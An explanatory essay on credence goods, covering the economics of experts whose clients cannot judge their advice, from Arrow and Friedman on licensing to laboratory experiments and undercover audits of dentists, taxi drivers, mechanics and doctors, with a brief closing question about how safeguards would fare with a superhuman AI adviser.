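# Professionals whose expertise exceeds their clients' ability to judge them

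## Why a client cannot tell good expert advice from bad

Doctors, dentists, lawyers, mechanics and financial advisers usually know better than their clients what the clients need. Clients pay for both a diagnosis and the work that follows from it, often from the same person, and many cannot judge the diagnosis even after they have paid for the work. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly in medicine and car repair, but professions and states began creating safeguards against it long before that.

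When a dentist recommends a crown, a cap that covers a damaged tooth, the patient can learn the price, check that the dentist holds a licence, and notice whether the tooth hurts. She can look at the X-ray, but she probably cannot read it. She cannot find out whether the tooth would crack without a crown, or whether a much cheaper filling would last as long. If the tooth feels fine after the treatment, she still does not know whether she needed the crown, because the tooth would feel fine either way. She can no longer see how the tooth would have fared untreated, because the dentist had to drill it to fit the crown.

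A toothache does not prove that the dentist missed something. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was sound at the last check-up. The patient could pay for a second opinion, but if the two dentists disagree, she cannot judge which is right. Dentists can disagree even about whether a patient needs treatment at all. In a field experiment described in *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment.

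In economics, a principal, such as a patient, delegates a task to an agent, such as a dentist. The two may have different interests and information. Many agents cause little trouble because the principal can inspect the result, as when someone who hires a painter looks at the wall. A patient cannot judge a dentist's work this way. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) that patients have to hand over much of their freedom of choice because they lack the knowledge to decide on treatment, referral or a stay in hospital.

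### Search, experience and credence goods

Buyers can judge some purchases better than others. In 1970 the American economist Phillip Nelson proposed a classification, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates with everyday purchases. Petrol is an ordinary good, since buyers already know what it is and where to get it. Clothes are search goods, because buyers inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good, because buyers learn its quality by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, a good or service that leaves buyers unable to tell, even after use, whether it was the one they needed. Its typical example was repair services.

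Timing is only part of the difference between wine and a crown. A better wine gives the drinker more pleasure, so its quality shows. With a credence good the client's benefit stops rising once the treatment is sufficient, as Dulleck and colleagues note. A crown on a tooth that needed only a filling brings no extra benefit, and usually no extra discomfort, by which the patient might notice the mistake. (Some economists also use the term for goods such as organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna, where buyers know exactly what they want and cannot tell whether they got it. Clients of experts have the further difficulty of not knowing what they need.)

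In the standard account, the customer can see afterwards whether the problem persists, according to Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. A car owner can learn a good deal from this, but a patient can conclude much less, because some people recover without treatment and others die despite good treatment. Arrow thought recovery was as unpredictable as illness, and added that nobody has severe illnesses often enough to learn from experience. A litigant who loses does not know whether the case was hopeless or the lawyer was bad, and a saver whose fund falls in a bad year is in much the same position.

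There is some evidence that this ignorance changes what clients receive. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a study in which the average person in Switzerland was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in their health or their willingness to have surgery, so the gap does not measure how many operations were needless. But it is consistent with surgeons recommending fewer operations to people who can challenge their advice.

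### Overtreatment, undertreatment and overcharging

An expert can serve a client badly in three ways, which a leaking car cooler can illustrate. Suppose the mechanic can replace either a cheap gasket or the whole cooler. Overtreatment means providing a more expensive service than the client's problem requires, such as a new cooler when a gasket would have stopped the leak. Undertreatment means providing a service that does not solve the problem, such as a new gasket on a cooler that is beyond repair, so that the leak returns after a few days. Overcharging means billing for more than the mechanic provided. The example comes from Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, and the table adds an honest repair for comparison.

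| | The car needed | The mechanic fitted | The bill lists | The owner notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | New cooler | New cooler | New cooler | The leak stops |
| Overtreatment | New gasket | New cooler | New cooler | The leak stops |
| Overcharging | New gasket | New gasket | New cooler | The leak stops |
| Undertreatment | New cooler | New gasket | New gasket | The leak stops, then returns |

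A car owner cannot tell an honest repair from overtreatment or overcharging, because in each case he pays for a cooler and drives away in a car that works. A client can notice only undertreatment, and even that is hard to detect in medicine or law.

A little information helps a customer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention the folk advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car. An old cooler in the boot is decent evidence that the mechanic fitted a new one, which makes it difficult to overcharge by billing for a replacement that never happened. To rule out overtreatment as well, meaning the replacement of a cooler that still worked, the owner must be able to tell a ruined cooler from a sound one, and an owner who can do that has little need for the mechanic's diagnosis.

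Money spent on undertreatment is almost entirely wasted, and overtreatment uses parts and labour worth more than the benefit they bring. Overcharging at first only moves money from the client to the expert, but in the long run it also does damage if people who fear it pay for several opinions, put off repairs or avoid experts altogether. Financial advice fits these categories less neatly, because an unsuitable investment is often the wrong kind for the saver rather than too much or too little. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer call this mistreatment.

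### Dishonesty, unconscious bias and incompetence

A dentist who recommends an unnecessary crown may know that a filling would do but want the fee. He may also believe the crown is needed, because over the years he has come to see a need for whatever treatment earns him a fee. Or he may have misread the X-ray. The patient hears the same recommendation in all three cases, and a dentist who believes what he says may well sound more convincing than one who is lying.

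Economists have written mostly about experts who lie. Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge in a footnote that experts also differ in ability and may skimp on the diagnosis, but they set both problems aside as less specific to credence goods. That is a fair choice for a theory of incentives, but it causes trouble when researchers apply the theory's vocabulary to field data. The Swiss dental experiment counted every recommendation of treatment as fraudulent because the patient needed none, so a dentist who honestly misread the X-ray would be among the 50 dentists counted.

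Evidence on unconscious bias is harder to find. In a laboratory experiment by Beck and colleagues (2014), professional car mechanics supplied unnecessary services significantly more often than other participants did. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer suggest that the mechanics may have been following rules of thumb from their training. If so, mechanics can make needless repairs out of habit, without deciding to cheat. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman suspected something similar of whole professions. He thought that talk of quality gave well-meaning doctors a "comforting rationalization" for policies they would otherwise have rejected, and he did not accuse the leaders of American medicine of deliberately keeping newcomers out to raise their own incomes. The experiment has other possible explanations and Friedman was conjecturing, so neither shows how often sincere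 experts convince themselves that profitable advice is right.

Incompetence is just as hard for a client to detect as dishonesty. Jesilow, Geis and O'Brien, in *Auto Repair Fraud and Incompetence*, surveyed what researchers knew about bad car repairs and found motorists highly aggrieved. But a motorist's complaint records a bad repair or a large bill, not whether the mechanic was dishonest or incompetent.

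Bad advice can come from greed, sincere bias or incompetence, and the remedies differ. The threat of punishment may deter a liar, but it does little to deter an expert who believes his own advice. It helps more to remove the fee that biases him, or to have someone who doesn't earn that fee review the case. An incompetent expert needs training or a different job. The causes also leave different patterns across many clients, though no single client can see them. Incompetence should lead to both too little treatment and too much, whereas greed and bias should both lead to errors that favour whatever pays the expert. A researcher with hundreds of cases can look for that pattern, but even then it is difficult to tell greed from sincere bias.

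### Do professional rules protect clients or incomes?

Where clients cannot judge experts, professions adopt rules that ordinary businesses do without. One might instead expect clients to stop buying, or experts to cheat without limit. Arrow's 1963 paper gives the classic explanation for these rules. Some forty years later Savedoff, writing from the World Health Organization, credited it with creating health economics as a discipline.

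Arrow started from the theorem that if people can trade everything that matters to them at a price, competition leads to an outcome that no rearrangement could improve for everyone. Medicine does not meet this condition, because two things that matter a great deal to sick people have no proper market. They cannot buy full insurance against the risk that treatment will not help, and they cannot shop sensibly for medical knowledge, because a buyer who knew enough to measure the value of a piece of information would already have it.

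If a patient could buy insurance against a bad outcome from treatment, she would in effect pay her doctor by results, and would have no reason to mind that the doctor knew more than she did. Arrow mentions a popular belief that the Chinese once paid their doctors this way, when well and not when sick. Insurers hold back from offering such cover because they cannot tell from a bad outcome whether anyone could have avoided it, and because full cover would weaken the incentive to try. The patient therefore wants some other assurance that the doctor is using his knowledge for her.

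On Arrow's account, professional norms supply that assurance. The doctors he described hardly advertised and did not compete openly on price. Patients expected a doctor's advice about further treatment to have nothing to do with what the doctor would earn from it. Arrow thought this conduct signaled that doctors could be trusted. A doctor who bargained like a salesman would destroy that trust, which was part of what he was selling. Strict entry requirements reduce the patient's remaining doubt, which is about the doctor's competence. Arrow found this a more plausible explanation of licensing than doctors seeking a monopoly to raise their incomes. He conceded that existing doctors gain from restricted entry, but thought the public pressure for it must have deeper causes.

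Friedman had written a year earlier that there was little public pressure for licensing laws, and that the demand for them almost always comes from the occupation itself. Barbers care intensely about the rules of barbering, while their customers spend a small part of their income on haircuts and do not go to the legislature to testify. Practitioners then run the licensing system. Friedman quoted the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn's finding that three quarters of American licensing boards consisted entirely of members of the occupation they licensed.

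In medicine he traced the control to the schools. Nearly every state licensed only graduates of medical schools it had approved, and its list nearly always matched the American Medical Association's. During the Depression the association's council on education wrote to the schools, saying they were admitting more students than they could properly train, and within a year or two every school had cut its intake. Many doctors fled Germany and Austria after 1933, yet the United States admitted the same number of foreign-trained doctors to practice in the next five years as in the previous five.

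The refugee figure and the association's recommendation that states license only citizens are both hard to reconcile with a simple concern for quality. They show how doctors used licensing once they had it, but not that patients could have chosen well without it, and Arrow's argument depends on patients being unable to do so. Both accounts can be true, since clients who cannot judge quality want a guarantee, and the people best placed to write it profit from writing it narrowly. Arrow himself allowed for some reinforcement from ordinary profit motives. He also noted that a licence attests to training but does not guarantee good performance later. In a footnote, he granted that doctors may once have known little more than their patients. The market depended on both sides believing that doctors knew much more, so a profession can have its clients' trust even when it has little to offer them.

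Friedman's free market in medicine, like Arrow's regulated one, depends on someone other than the patient who can tell good medicine from bad. Friedman wanted to replace licences with certificates, which would inform the public but leave people free to hire someone without one. He also imagined large medical firms, "department stores of medicine", that would choose good doctors for patients and protect their own reputations. Anyone harmed by fraud or negligence could go to court. Both the firms and the courts would need people with medical skill to judge doctors, and Friedman complained that doctors were reluctant to testify against one another.

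### The safeguards, and the question about AI

The main safeguards are meant to make up for the judgement the client lacks. Pay can be arranged so that experts don't profit from bad advice, as when a country separates doctors from pharmacies so that doctors gain nothing by prescribing more drugs. Licensing keeps people without approved training out of the occupation. Under a code of ethics, such as the Hippocratic Oath, experts promise to put the client's need before their own gain. Fiduciary duty legally obliges experts to act with loyalty and care towards the client. Reputation and liability discourage bad work, since an expert who is found out may lose future clients or have to pay damages. Gatekeepers, such as auditors and credit rating agencies, are outside certifiers that third parties rely on. In peer checking, someone equally able to judge the work reviews it.

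If an AI system gave better advice than any human expert, everyone, including doctors and judges, would be in the position of the dental patient. Optimists note that people already rely on experts they cannot judge, mostly safely, which suggests that good institutions can stand in for understanding. Pessimists note that experts have often exploited their clients' ignorance, and that when something stopped them, it was usually a check by another expert, as when a second dentist reads the X-ray. No human could check an adviser that surpassed every human, which leaves open how much protection the other safeguards would give.

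## When prices, liability and verification make an expert honest

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 model, clients cannot judge an expert, but they can infer from his prices how he will treat them, and they stay away if they expect fraud. Under certain conditions, an expert who cares only about money will therefore post prices that remove his own reason to cheat. This result does not depend on professional ethics or a concern for reputation.

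### The model and its conditions

In the example of the leaking car cooler, the mechanic first posts two prices, one for a new gasket and one for a new cooler. The car owner sees the prices and decides whether to bring in her car. She knows how likely she is to need a new cooler, but not whether she needs one. The mechanic then diagnoses the problem, which in the model he always does correctly, and carries out one of the two repairs. A new cooler fixes either problem, while a gasket fixes only the small one. Finally, he charges one of the two posted prices, which need not be the price of the repair he did.

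Dulleck and Kerschbamer proved that every client gets the repair she needs if three conditions hold. Clients must be alike, with the same chance of having the big problem and the same benefit from a working car. They must commit to the mechanic who makes the diagnosis rather than take it to another shop. And the market must have either liability or verifiability. Liability requires the expert to provide a service sufficient to solve the problem, which prevents undertreatment. Verifiability means the client can see which service she received, though not whether she needed it, which prevents overcharging. Neither forbids overtreatment, so prices have to prevent it.

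Commitment is a fair assumption when diagnosis involves much of the work of the repair. A mechanic who has taken a gearbox apart to find a fault, for example, can fix it before putting it back together. The assumption is poor for prescriptions, which patients can take to any pharmacy. If clients can cheaply get a second opinion but cannot verify the work, honest pricing can break down. Mechanics in that market have to charge the same for small and big repairs, as the next section explains, so owners with small problems pay for part of the big repairs. A rival can attract those owners by offering only small repairs, at a lower price. Mechanics then specialise, and some owners pay for two diagnoses.

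Differences between clients can also lead an expert to sell unnecessary treatment. Suppose a single expert can offer several price lists to clients who differ in how likely they are to have the big problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that he would sell an honest diagnosis at a high price to clients who probably have the small problem, and sell the rest the expensive treatment at a reduced price, whether they needed it or not.

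### The prices that keep a selfish mechanic honest

For an experiment published in 2011, Dulleck and colleagues assigned numbers to the model. The client has an even chance of having the big problem. A working car is worth 10 points to her. The cheap repair costs the mechanic 2 points and the expensive one 6. If they don't trade, each gets 1.6 points. Prices are whole numbers.

With neither liability nor verifiability, a selfish mechanic always fits a gasket and bills for a cooler. The owner can foresee this. A gasket works half the time, so it is worth 5 points to her on average. She must keep at least 1.6 of them to make the visit worthwhile, so she will pay at most 3. After the cost of the gasket, the mechanic would earn 1 point, less than the 1.6 he would get by closing the garage. The market collapses, although an honest repair would give the two of them an average of 6 points to share.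 The mechanic would gain if the owner believed a promise of honest work, but she has no reason to believe it.

Liability revives the market because the mechanic now has to fix the car. He fits a gasket when that is enough and a cooler when it isn't, at an average cost of 4 points. He still bills for a cooler every time, because the owner cannot see what he did. She expects this, but she will pay up to 8 points because the car is certain to work. He earns 4 points on average and she keeps 2. He has no reason to overtreat, since an unnecessary cooler would cost him 4 points more without raising the bill. In effect, the owner has agreed to pay 8 points for a working car whatever is wrong with it, so the false bills do no harm.

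Under verifiability, the mechanic must charge for the repair he did, so he prefers whichever repair has the larger markup (price minus cost). The owner can calculate both markups from the price list, and she will pay no more than the repair she expects is worth to her.

| Prices posted | What the mechanic does | The most the owner will pay | Mechanic's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger markup on the gasket | Always fits a gasket | 3 for a gasket | 1 |
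| Larger markup on the cooler | Always fits a cooler | 8 for a cooler | 2 |
| Equal markups | Fits whichever the car needs | 6 for a gasket, 10 for a cooler | 4 |

The mechanic does best with equal markups. At prices of 6 and 10, he earns 4 points on either repair, so he gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. The owner pays 8 on average, the same as under liability. If several mechanics compete, prices fall and owners get more of the gains, but the mechanics still choose the right repairs.

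This solution rests on two demanding assumptions. The first is that clients know the mechanic's costs, since otherwise they can't tell whether the markups are equal. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this assumption very strong. The second is that a mechanic who earns the same from either repair will choose the right one, even though equal markups only remove the reason to cheat and don't add a reason to be honest.

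Some real prices slightly resemble the model's. Many garages set a standard time for each job and charge the same hourly rate for all of them, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer interpret as a rough form of equal markups. Taxis nearly have both safeguards, because the meter records the trip and the passenger pays on arrival. The driver can cheat only by taking a detour. The fixed charge at the start of each ride discourages this by making two short trips more profitable than one long one, at least when other passengers are waiting.

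### What 936 students did

Dulleck and colleagues recruited 936 students to play this game for money. Each group had four sellers and four clients, who kept their roles for 16 rounds and earned 14 euros each on average. The experiment had 16 conditions, one for every combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. Economists have since reused the design many times, recently with language models as players.

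The table shows the four conditions without reputation or competition. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

| | Neither rule | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Undertreatment of clients with the big problem | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
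| Overcharging of clients with the small problem | 88% | Impossible | 75% | Impossible |
| Client's average points per round | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

Liability worked roughly as the theory predicted. Verifiability, which should have worked just as well, did not measurably increase trade or efficiency. In both conditions without liability, clients earned less than the 1.6 points they would have earned by never trading. They were slow to learn this. They traded in the next round 57% of the time after a treatment that worked, and only 32% of the time after undertreatment. Clients paid an average of 7.8 points with liability alone, compared with 7.1 with neither rule, but they still earned much more overall.

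Reputation helped only partly. Where neither rule applied, letting clients recognise sellers they had met before raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%. Undertreatment did not change, so clients trusted the sellers more but got no better treatment. Clients in this experiment knew only their own history with a seller, which limits the effect of reputation. But Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a later experiment by Mimra and colleagues in which public records of sellers' past behaviour did not reliably reduce fraud either.

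Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought in more clients. Without liability or verification, it did not make sellers more honest, and efficiency stayed below 20%. Reputation and competition had more effect where clients could verify the treatment, and together they raised efficiency from 16% to 46%. That was the highest efficiency in any market without liability, but it was far below 71%, the lowest in any market with liability.

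### Why verifiability failed

Under verifiability, only about 4% of the price lists that sellers posted had equal markups. About 95% had a larger markup on the cheap treatment, which rewards undertreatment. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which give the seller a profit of 4 points and 2 points respectively. These prices look fair because the seller and the client would each earn an average of 3 points if the seller always treated correctly.

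Equal markups worked badly even when sellers used them, so their rarity is only part of the explanation. Sellers who posted them overtreated 40% of the clients who had the small problem, compared with 5% under verifiability as a whole. At prices of 4 and 8, the equal-markup prices that sellers chose most often, the seller earns 2 points whichever treatment he provides. A client with the small problem keeps 6 points if she gets the cheap treatment and 2 if she gets the expensive one. A purely selfish seller doesn't care which she gets, but a seller who dislikes earning less than his client will give her the expensive treatment, because it brings her earnings down to his without reducing his own.

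Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, tested this explanation with new experiments designed to sort sellers by their attitude to other people's earnings. Sellers differed widely. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, fewer than a quarter behaved like the selfish seller of the standard theory. Equal markups leave a seller financially indifferent between treatments, so a little envy or spite can decide which one he chooses. Liability is less sensitive to these motives, because an envious seller who overtreats under liability alone pays for the extra work himself and the client's bill does not change.

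Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also discuss a model by Hilger in which clients do not know what each treatment costs the expert. Some experts then gain by copying the price list of an expert with different costs, and experts are no longer always honest. This cannot explain the students' behaviour, since everyone in the laboratory knew the costs, but it is a serious problem for equal markups outside the laboratory, where few patients, for example, know what a crown costs their dentist.

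The failure also undermined the common advice to ask for the replaced part, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer had endorsed in 2006. In 2011, they and Sutter noted that their experiment did not support it as a remedy.

### The sellers who treated clients correctly

The theory's most pessimistic prediction also failed. Without liability or verifiability, there should have been no trade, and any seller who did find a client should have undertreated her whenever he could. Yet 27% of sellers with neither rule gave the correct treatment in every round, as did 16% of sellers under verifiability alone. Other sellers were as selfish as the theory assumes. More than a quarter of those with neither rule, and 39% of those under verifiability alone, provided the cheap treatment every time.

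The 27% does not measure how many professionals are honest. Trade took place only 45% of the time, so the average seller met just three or four clients with the big problem in 16 rounds, and treating one of them correctly cost him 4 points, or one euro. Overcharging was also common, so a seller who always chose the right treatment may still have sent dishonest bills. Still, these sellers gave up money to help strangers who could not identify them, which a theory of purely selfish experts cannot explain.

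People seem readier to inflate a bill than to leave a client's problem unsolved. *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) reports an experiment in which a heavy penalty effectively forced experts to solve the problem, but clients could not check which solution they received. Unlike the mechanic in the 2006 model, the experts named a price only after the diagnosis, and clients could refuse it. About 60% of experts who saw a mild problem described it as severe so that they could charge more, and only about 5% never lied, even when honesty cost them money. Clients accepted roughly 80% of the high-priced offers. The experiment also shows how much the 2006 model depends on prices posted in advance, because a mechanic who sets his price after the diagnosis can gain a good deal by exaggerating the fault, while one who has already committed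 to a single price for a working car gains nothing.

### Liability outside the laboratory

Liability could not fail in the 2011 experiment because the rules gave sellers no way to undertreat. Outside the laboratory, someone has to notice that the treatment failed and show that the expert was to blame. A car may run for weeks before the old trouble returns, so a mechanic's liability is useful only if it lasts that long. Over a longer period, though, the car may break down for other reasons, and an owner with a full guarantee has less reason to look after it.

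Doctors are even harder to hold liable for results, since a failed treatment does not prove undertreatment. A patient may know that she is still in pain but be unable to prove it in court. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that she could also invent the pain to claim compensation, and that her doctor could insist the treatment had worked when he knew it had not. If the outcome cannot show whether she was undertreated, the court has to determine what treatment she needed. A judge can do this no better than the patient and has to rely on other doctors. This is one reason liability for malpractice generally depends on whether the doctor met professional standards rather than whether the patient recovered.

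A single price encourages undertreatment when liability is weak. Health maintenance organizations, which provide medical care to their members in the United States for a fixed fee, resemble the mechanic who charges one price for a working car. Liability should lead such an organization to look for the cheapest treatment that works, because without it the organization earns more by providing a cheaper one that doesn't. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention complaints that these organizations undertreated patients, and note that the organizations had sought, and sometimes obtained, legal relief from liability. Some of the complaints may have come from patients whose cheap treatment was sufficient, since this is hard for a patient to judge.

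Errors in diagnosis create the opposite danger, because an expert who might have to pay for undertreatment can protect himself by overtreating. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets*, studied a market in which clients had a 40% chance of the big problem and experts paid a penalty of 50 points if the cheap service failed. Suppose both services have a markup of 40, and the expert's test is right 70% of the time. When the test indicates a small problem, there is still a 22% chance that the problem is big. The cheap service then carries an expected penalty of about 11 points, which cuts its profit to about 29, so a selfish expert gives everyone the expensive service. He will follow the test only if the cheap service has the higher markup. For example, if the markup on the expensive service falls to 20, the cheap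 one is more profitable when the test indicates a small problem. In their experiment with 576 participants, experts with the less reliable test provided the efficient service less often than experts with a perfect one, and clients were less willing to trade with them.

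## What undercover tests of experts have found

Students in laboratory experiments know that researchers are watching them, and their decisions don't affect anyone's teeth or car. To see how working professionals behave, economists pose as clients. In an audit study, they take a problem whose correct treatment they already know to many experts and record what each one recommends or charges. Unlike an ordinary client, they can then tell which experts were right.

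Researchers can also change one thing about the client, such as his clothes, and decide at random which experts see which version. If the experts treat the two versions differently by more than chance would produce, that change is the reason.

Undercover tests suit only problems that are minor, stable and easy to diagnose, so a mistake usually leaves the client with nothing worse than some pills, a filling or a detour. Experts may behave better or worse when deciding on surgery. The client is also usually a stranger, so the expert has less reason to please them than a regular client. But the expert also knows less about a stranger's history and may be more cautious as a result.

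### One patient and 180 dentists

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) needed a patient with a real but harmless problem for the Swiss dental experiment in *Health Services as Credence Goods*. They sent more than 6,000 emails and chose a man in his twenties with slight decay between two teeth. The decay had not gone through the enamel, and Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a tooth. Four dentists who helped with the study examined him separately, and all said he should keep brushing and have the tooth checked in a year. He then visited a random sample of 180 of the 865 dentists in the canton of Zurich and gave each the same X-ray. A new X-ray at the end showed that the decay had not advanced.

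Of the 180 dentists, 130 recommended no filling. The other 50 recommended between one and six fillings, at an average price of 535 Swiss francs (about $550), and together they chose at least 13 different teeth. A dentist who only wanted to sell a filling could have pointed to the real decay, so the variation in teeth suggests that some of them misread the X-ray.

The patient wore a suit and an expensive watch on half the visits, and wore cheap clothes and carried an old backpack on the other half. On half of each kind of visit, he also said he had sent his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was still waiting for an answer. In their 2017 working paper, Gottschalk and colleagues report how many dentists recommended fillings in each case.

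| | No hint of a second opinion | Hint of a second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Patient seemed less well off | 17 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Patient seemed well off | 9 of 45 | 12 of 45 |

Without the hint, dentists recommended fillings to the well-off patient about half as often as to the poorer one, even though he could afford more treatment. One of the dentists who helped with the study suggested that his colleagues might fill a poorer patient's tooth as a precaution because they doubted he would come back for check-ups. Dentists may also have held back with the richer patient to win his future business. The gap amounts to eight dentists and disappeared when the patient gave the hint, so the result is tentative until someone repeats the experiment.

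The hint made no measurable difference. Fillings were recommended by 24 of 90 dentists with it and 26 of 90 without it. Dentists who believed their own diagnosis had no reason to change it, and the others may have thought they could explain away a disagreement. A patient's knowledge seems to help more when the medical question is simple. For example, in Chinese audits, patients who signalled that they knew about antibiotic misuse received fewer antibiotics.

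Dentists with time to spare recommended more fillings. Those who recommended treatment could offer an appointment after 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the rest. Each extra day of waiting was associated with a drop of about one percentage point in the chance of an unneeded recommendation. The number of other dentists nearby made no measurable difference. It looks as though dentists with gaps in their schedules recommended unneeded treatment to fill them. But Gottschalk and colleagues could not assign waiting times at random, and a dentist who is bad at reading X-rays might also have fewer patients and so shorter waits. They doubted this explanation, since patients are poor judges of a diagnosis, but could not exclude it.

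They also argued that honest mistakes cannot fully explain the results, because a dentist who misreads an X-ray should misread it however the patient is dressed. That argument depends on the gap of eight dentists. Even if the gap is real, a dentist who fills a poorer patient's tooth as a precaution is not cheating him, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 50 dentists were dishonest.

A second opinion can be worth paying for. Suppose 30% of similar patients need a filling, and dentists recommend one to all of them and to 28% of the rest. A patient who is told he needs a filling then has about a 40% chance of not needing it. A second dentist would spot the mistake 72% of the time, which saves the patient about 150 francs on average, while a second examination costs about 93. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that the visit is worthwhile as long as fewer than 47% of such patients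 need a filling. The calculation assumes that the two dentists make their mistakes independently. If both tend to misread the same X-ray, a second opinion is worth less.

### Taxi passengers who seemed lost

A taxi driver may know both the route and the tariff better than his passenger. In a 2013 experiment in Athens, Balafoutas, Beck, Kerschbamer and Sutter separated these two advantages. Three researchers went to the same taxi stand and took three taxis, one after another, to the same destination. The first stated the destination in Greek, and the second did too but added that he did not know the city. The third said the same as the second, but in English. A Greek from out of town may not know the route but probably knows the tariff, which is the same throughout the country, whereas a foreigner may know neither.

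Over 348 taxi rides, drivers took longer detours with foreigners and with Greeks who said they were new to the city than with the local passenger, and the detours were about the same for both groups of strangers. But drivers overcharged 23% of the foreigners and only 6% of the Greeks, according to a survey of such experiments by Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017). Drivers exploited whichever kind of ignorance the passenger seemed to have. The experiment cannot rule out that they also overcharged foreigners more readily because they were foreign, but that would not explain the longer routes for Greeks who said they were new to the city.

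Overall, about 45% of the drivers took at least a short detour and 11% overcharged, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer. The researchers compared each ride with the shortest of the three, so some of the detours may have been honest differences in route. Detours cost the passenger less than one euro on average, while overcharging added about three euros, or a quarter of the fare. 77% of the foreigners paid the correct fare, even though the driver was unlikely ever to see them again.

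### Needless repairs and missed faults

Gottschalk and colleagues could not test for undertreatment, because that would have meant leaving a patient without treatment he needed. This is less of a problem with cars, so researchers can test whether mechanics miss faults as well as whether they invent them. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that in undercover visits Henry Schneider described in 2012, more than half of the repairs mechanics carried out were unnecessary. Undertreatment was also widespread. This combination points more to careless or incompetent diagnosis than to greed, since missing a fault loses the garage a sale. Schneider also had some of the researchers pose as customers who might come back, and mechanics did not treat them significantly better.

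His figure is a share of repairs, while the Swiss experiment's 28% is a share of dentists, so the two do not show that mechanics are worse than dentists. Garages also look much better in a German study by Rasch and Waibel, which used the German Automobile Association's tests of 134 garages and counted only charges for work they had not done. Kerschbamer and Sutter put the share that overcharged in this way at 4.5%, or about six garages. Garages with more competitors nearby overcharged less often, and those in financial trouble did so more often, but six cases are weak evidence for either pattern.

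Customers usually have less reason to question a large bill when an insurer pays it. For *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods* (2016), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter took computers to Austrian repair shops and told some of the shops that an insurer would pay. Those shops charged significantly more. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, the shops cheated mostly by charging for more working time than they had spent, and to a lesser extent by replacing parts that worked. This makes sense, because customers cannot inspect an hour of work as they can a replaced part. Greek taxi drivers also cheated passengers more often when the passengers said their employer would cover the fare.

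Kerschbamer and four colleagues are running a larger test, described in *Electronics Repair Study* (Kerschbamer 2026). Undercover customers are taking two repairs to each of 360 shops in 12 European countries. On one visit the customer names the repair he needs, and on the other he says he has no idea what is wrong. The ratio of the two bills from each shop will measure how much ignorance costs a customer. The visits should end in November 2026, and there are no results yet. Even a large difference will not prove that shops cheat, because a shop can reasonably charge for finding the fault when the customer hasn't named the repair.

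### Doctors who gained nothing from the drugs they gave

The dentists, drivers and repairers all stood to earn more from extra work, as did the financial and insurance advisers whom researchers have caught recommending products that paid high commissions. In *Overtreatment and benevolent provider moral hazard*, Lagarde and Blaauw (2022) tested whether doctors also overtreat when they make no profit from it. Moral hazard here means that a doctor has no reason to limit a cost that someone else pays. They call such a doctor benevolent only because he does not profit from the drugs, so he may still have motives other than the patient's interests.

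About 60% of private family doctors in South Africa write prescriptions that patients take to a pharmacy, so these doctors neither gain nor lose from the drugs they choose. The other 40% hand out the drugs themselves and charge a flat fee that covers both the consultation and the medicine. In many countries, doctors who supply drugs profit on each one, but the South African doctors pay for the drugs out of their fee. Like the mechanic who charges one price for a working car, they have little reason to overtreat.

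Lagarde and Blaauw sent trained fieldworkers to 113 of these flat-fee doctors in Johannesburg, each playing an otherwise healthy person in their early twenties who still had a cough a week after a cold. This is a textbook case of viral bronchitis, which clears up without treatment, and guidelines recommend at most something to relieve the symptoms. Every doctor saw two such patients, a week apart. One took whatever the doctor gave, while the other waited until the doctor had decided on a treatment and then asked for a prescription to take to a pharmacy. If the doctor agreed, the doctor no longer had to pay for the drugs.

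A South African ethics committee required the doctors' consent, so they knew that fieldworkers would visit within the next six months, but not exactly when or with what symptoms. Only four later reported any suspicion. Of the eligible doctors, 36% had agreed to take part. If the more competent or conscientious ones were more likely to agree, the results make South African doctors look better than they are.

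Even so, in the visits without a request for a prescription, where doctors mostly paid for the drugs themselves, 99% of patients received at least one drug they didn't need, and 71% received an antibiotic. Antibiotics do nothing for viral bronchitis, and overuse makes bacteria resistant to them. The request for a prescription left both figures essentially unchanged. The first could hardly have risen, but the second could. (Bronchitis is notorious for needless antibiotics, so neither figure is a fair measure of medicine as a whole.)

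When patients asked for a prescription, doctors recommended the same number of drugs, but the total cost was 37% higher, at about 139 rand instead of 101. Doctors chose more branded drugs and more from manufacturers in rich countries. These choices can greatly affect the cost, since the most expensive version of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, cost 15 times as much as the cheapest.

The 37% increase understates the effect of switching to prescriptions, because many doctors ignored the request and handed out the drugs anyway. The request raised the share of doctors who prescribed at least one drug by 41 percentage points. If the request affected the cost only through the doctors it caused to prescribe, their drugs cost about 92 rand more (38 rand divided by 0.41), which is nearly double.

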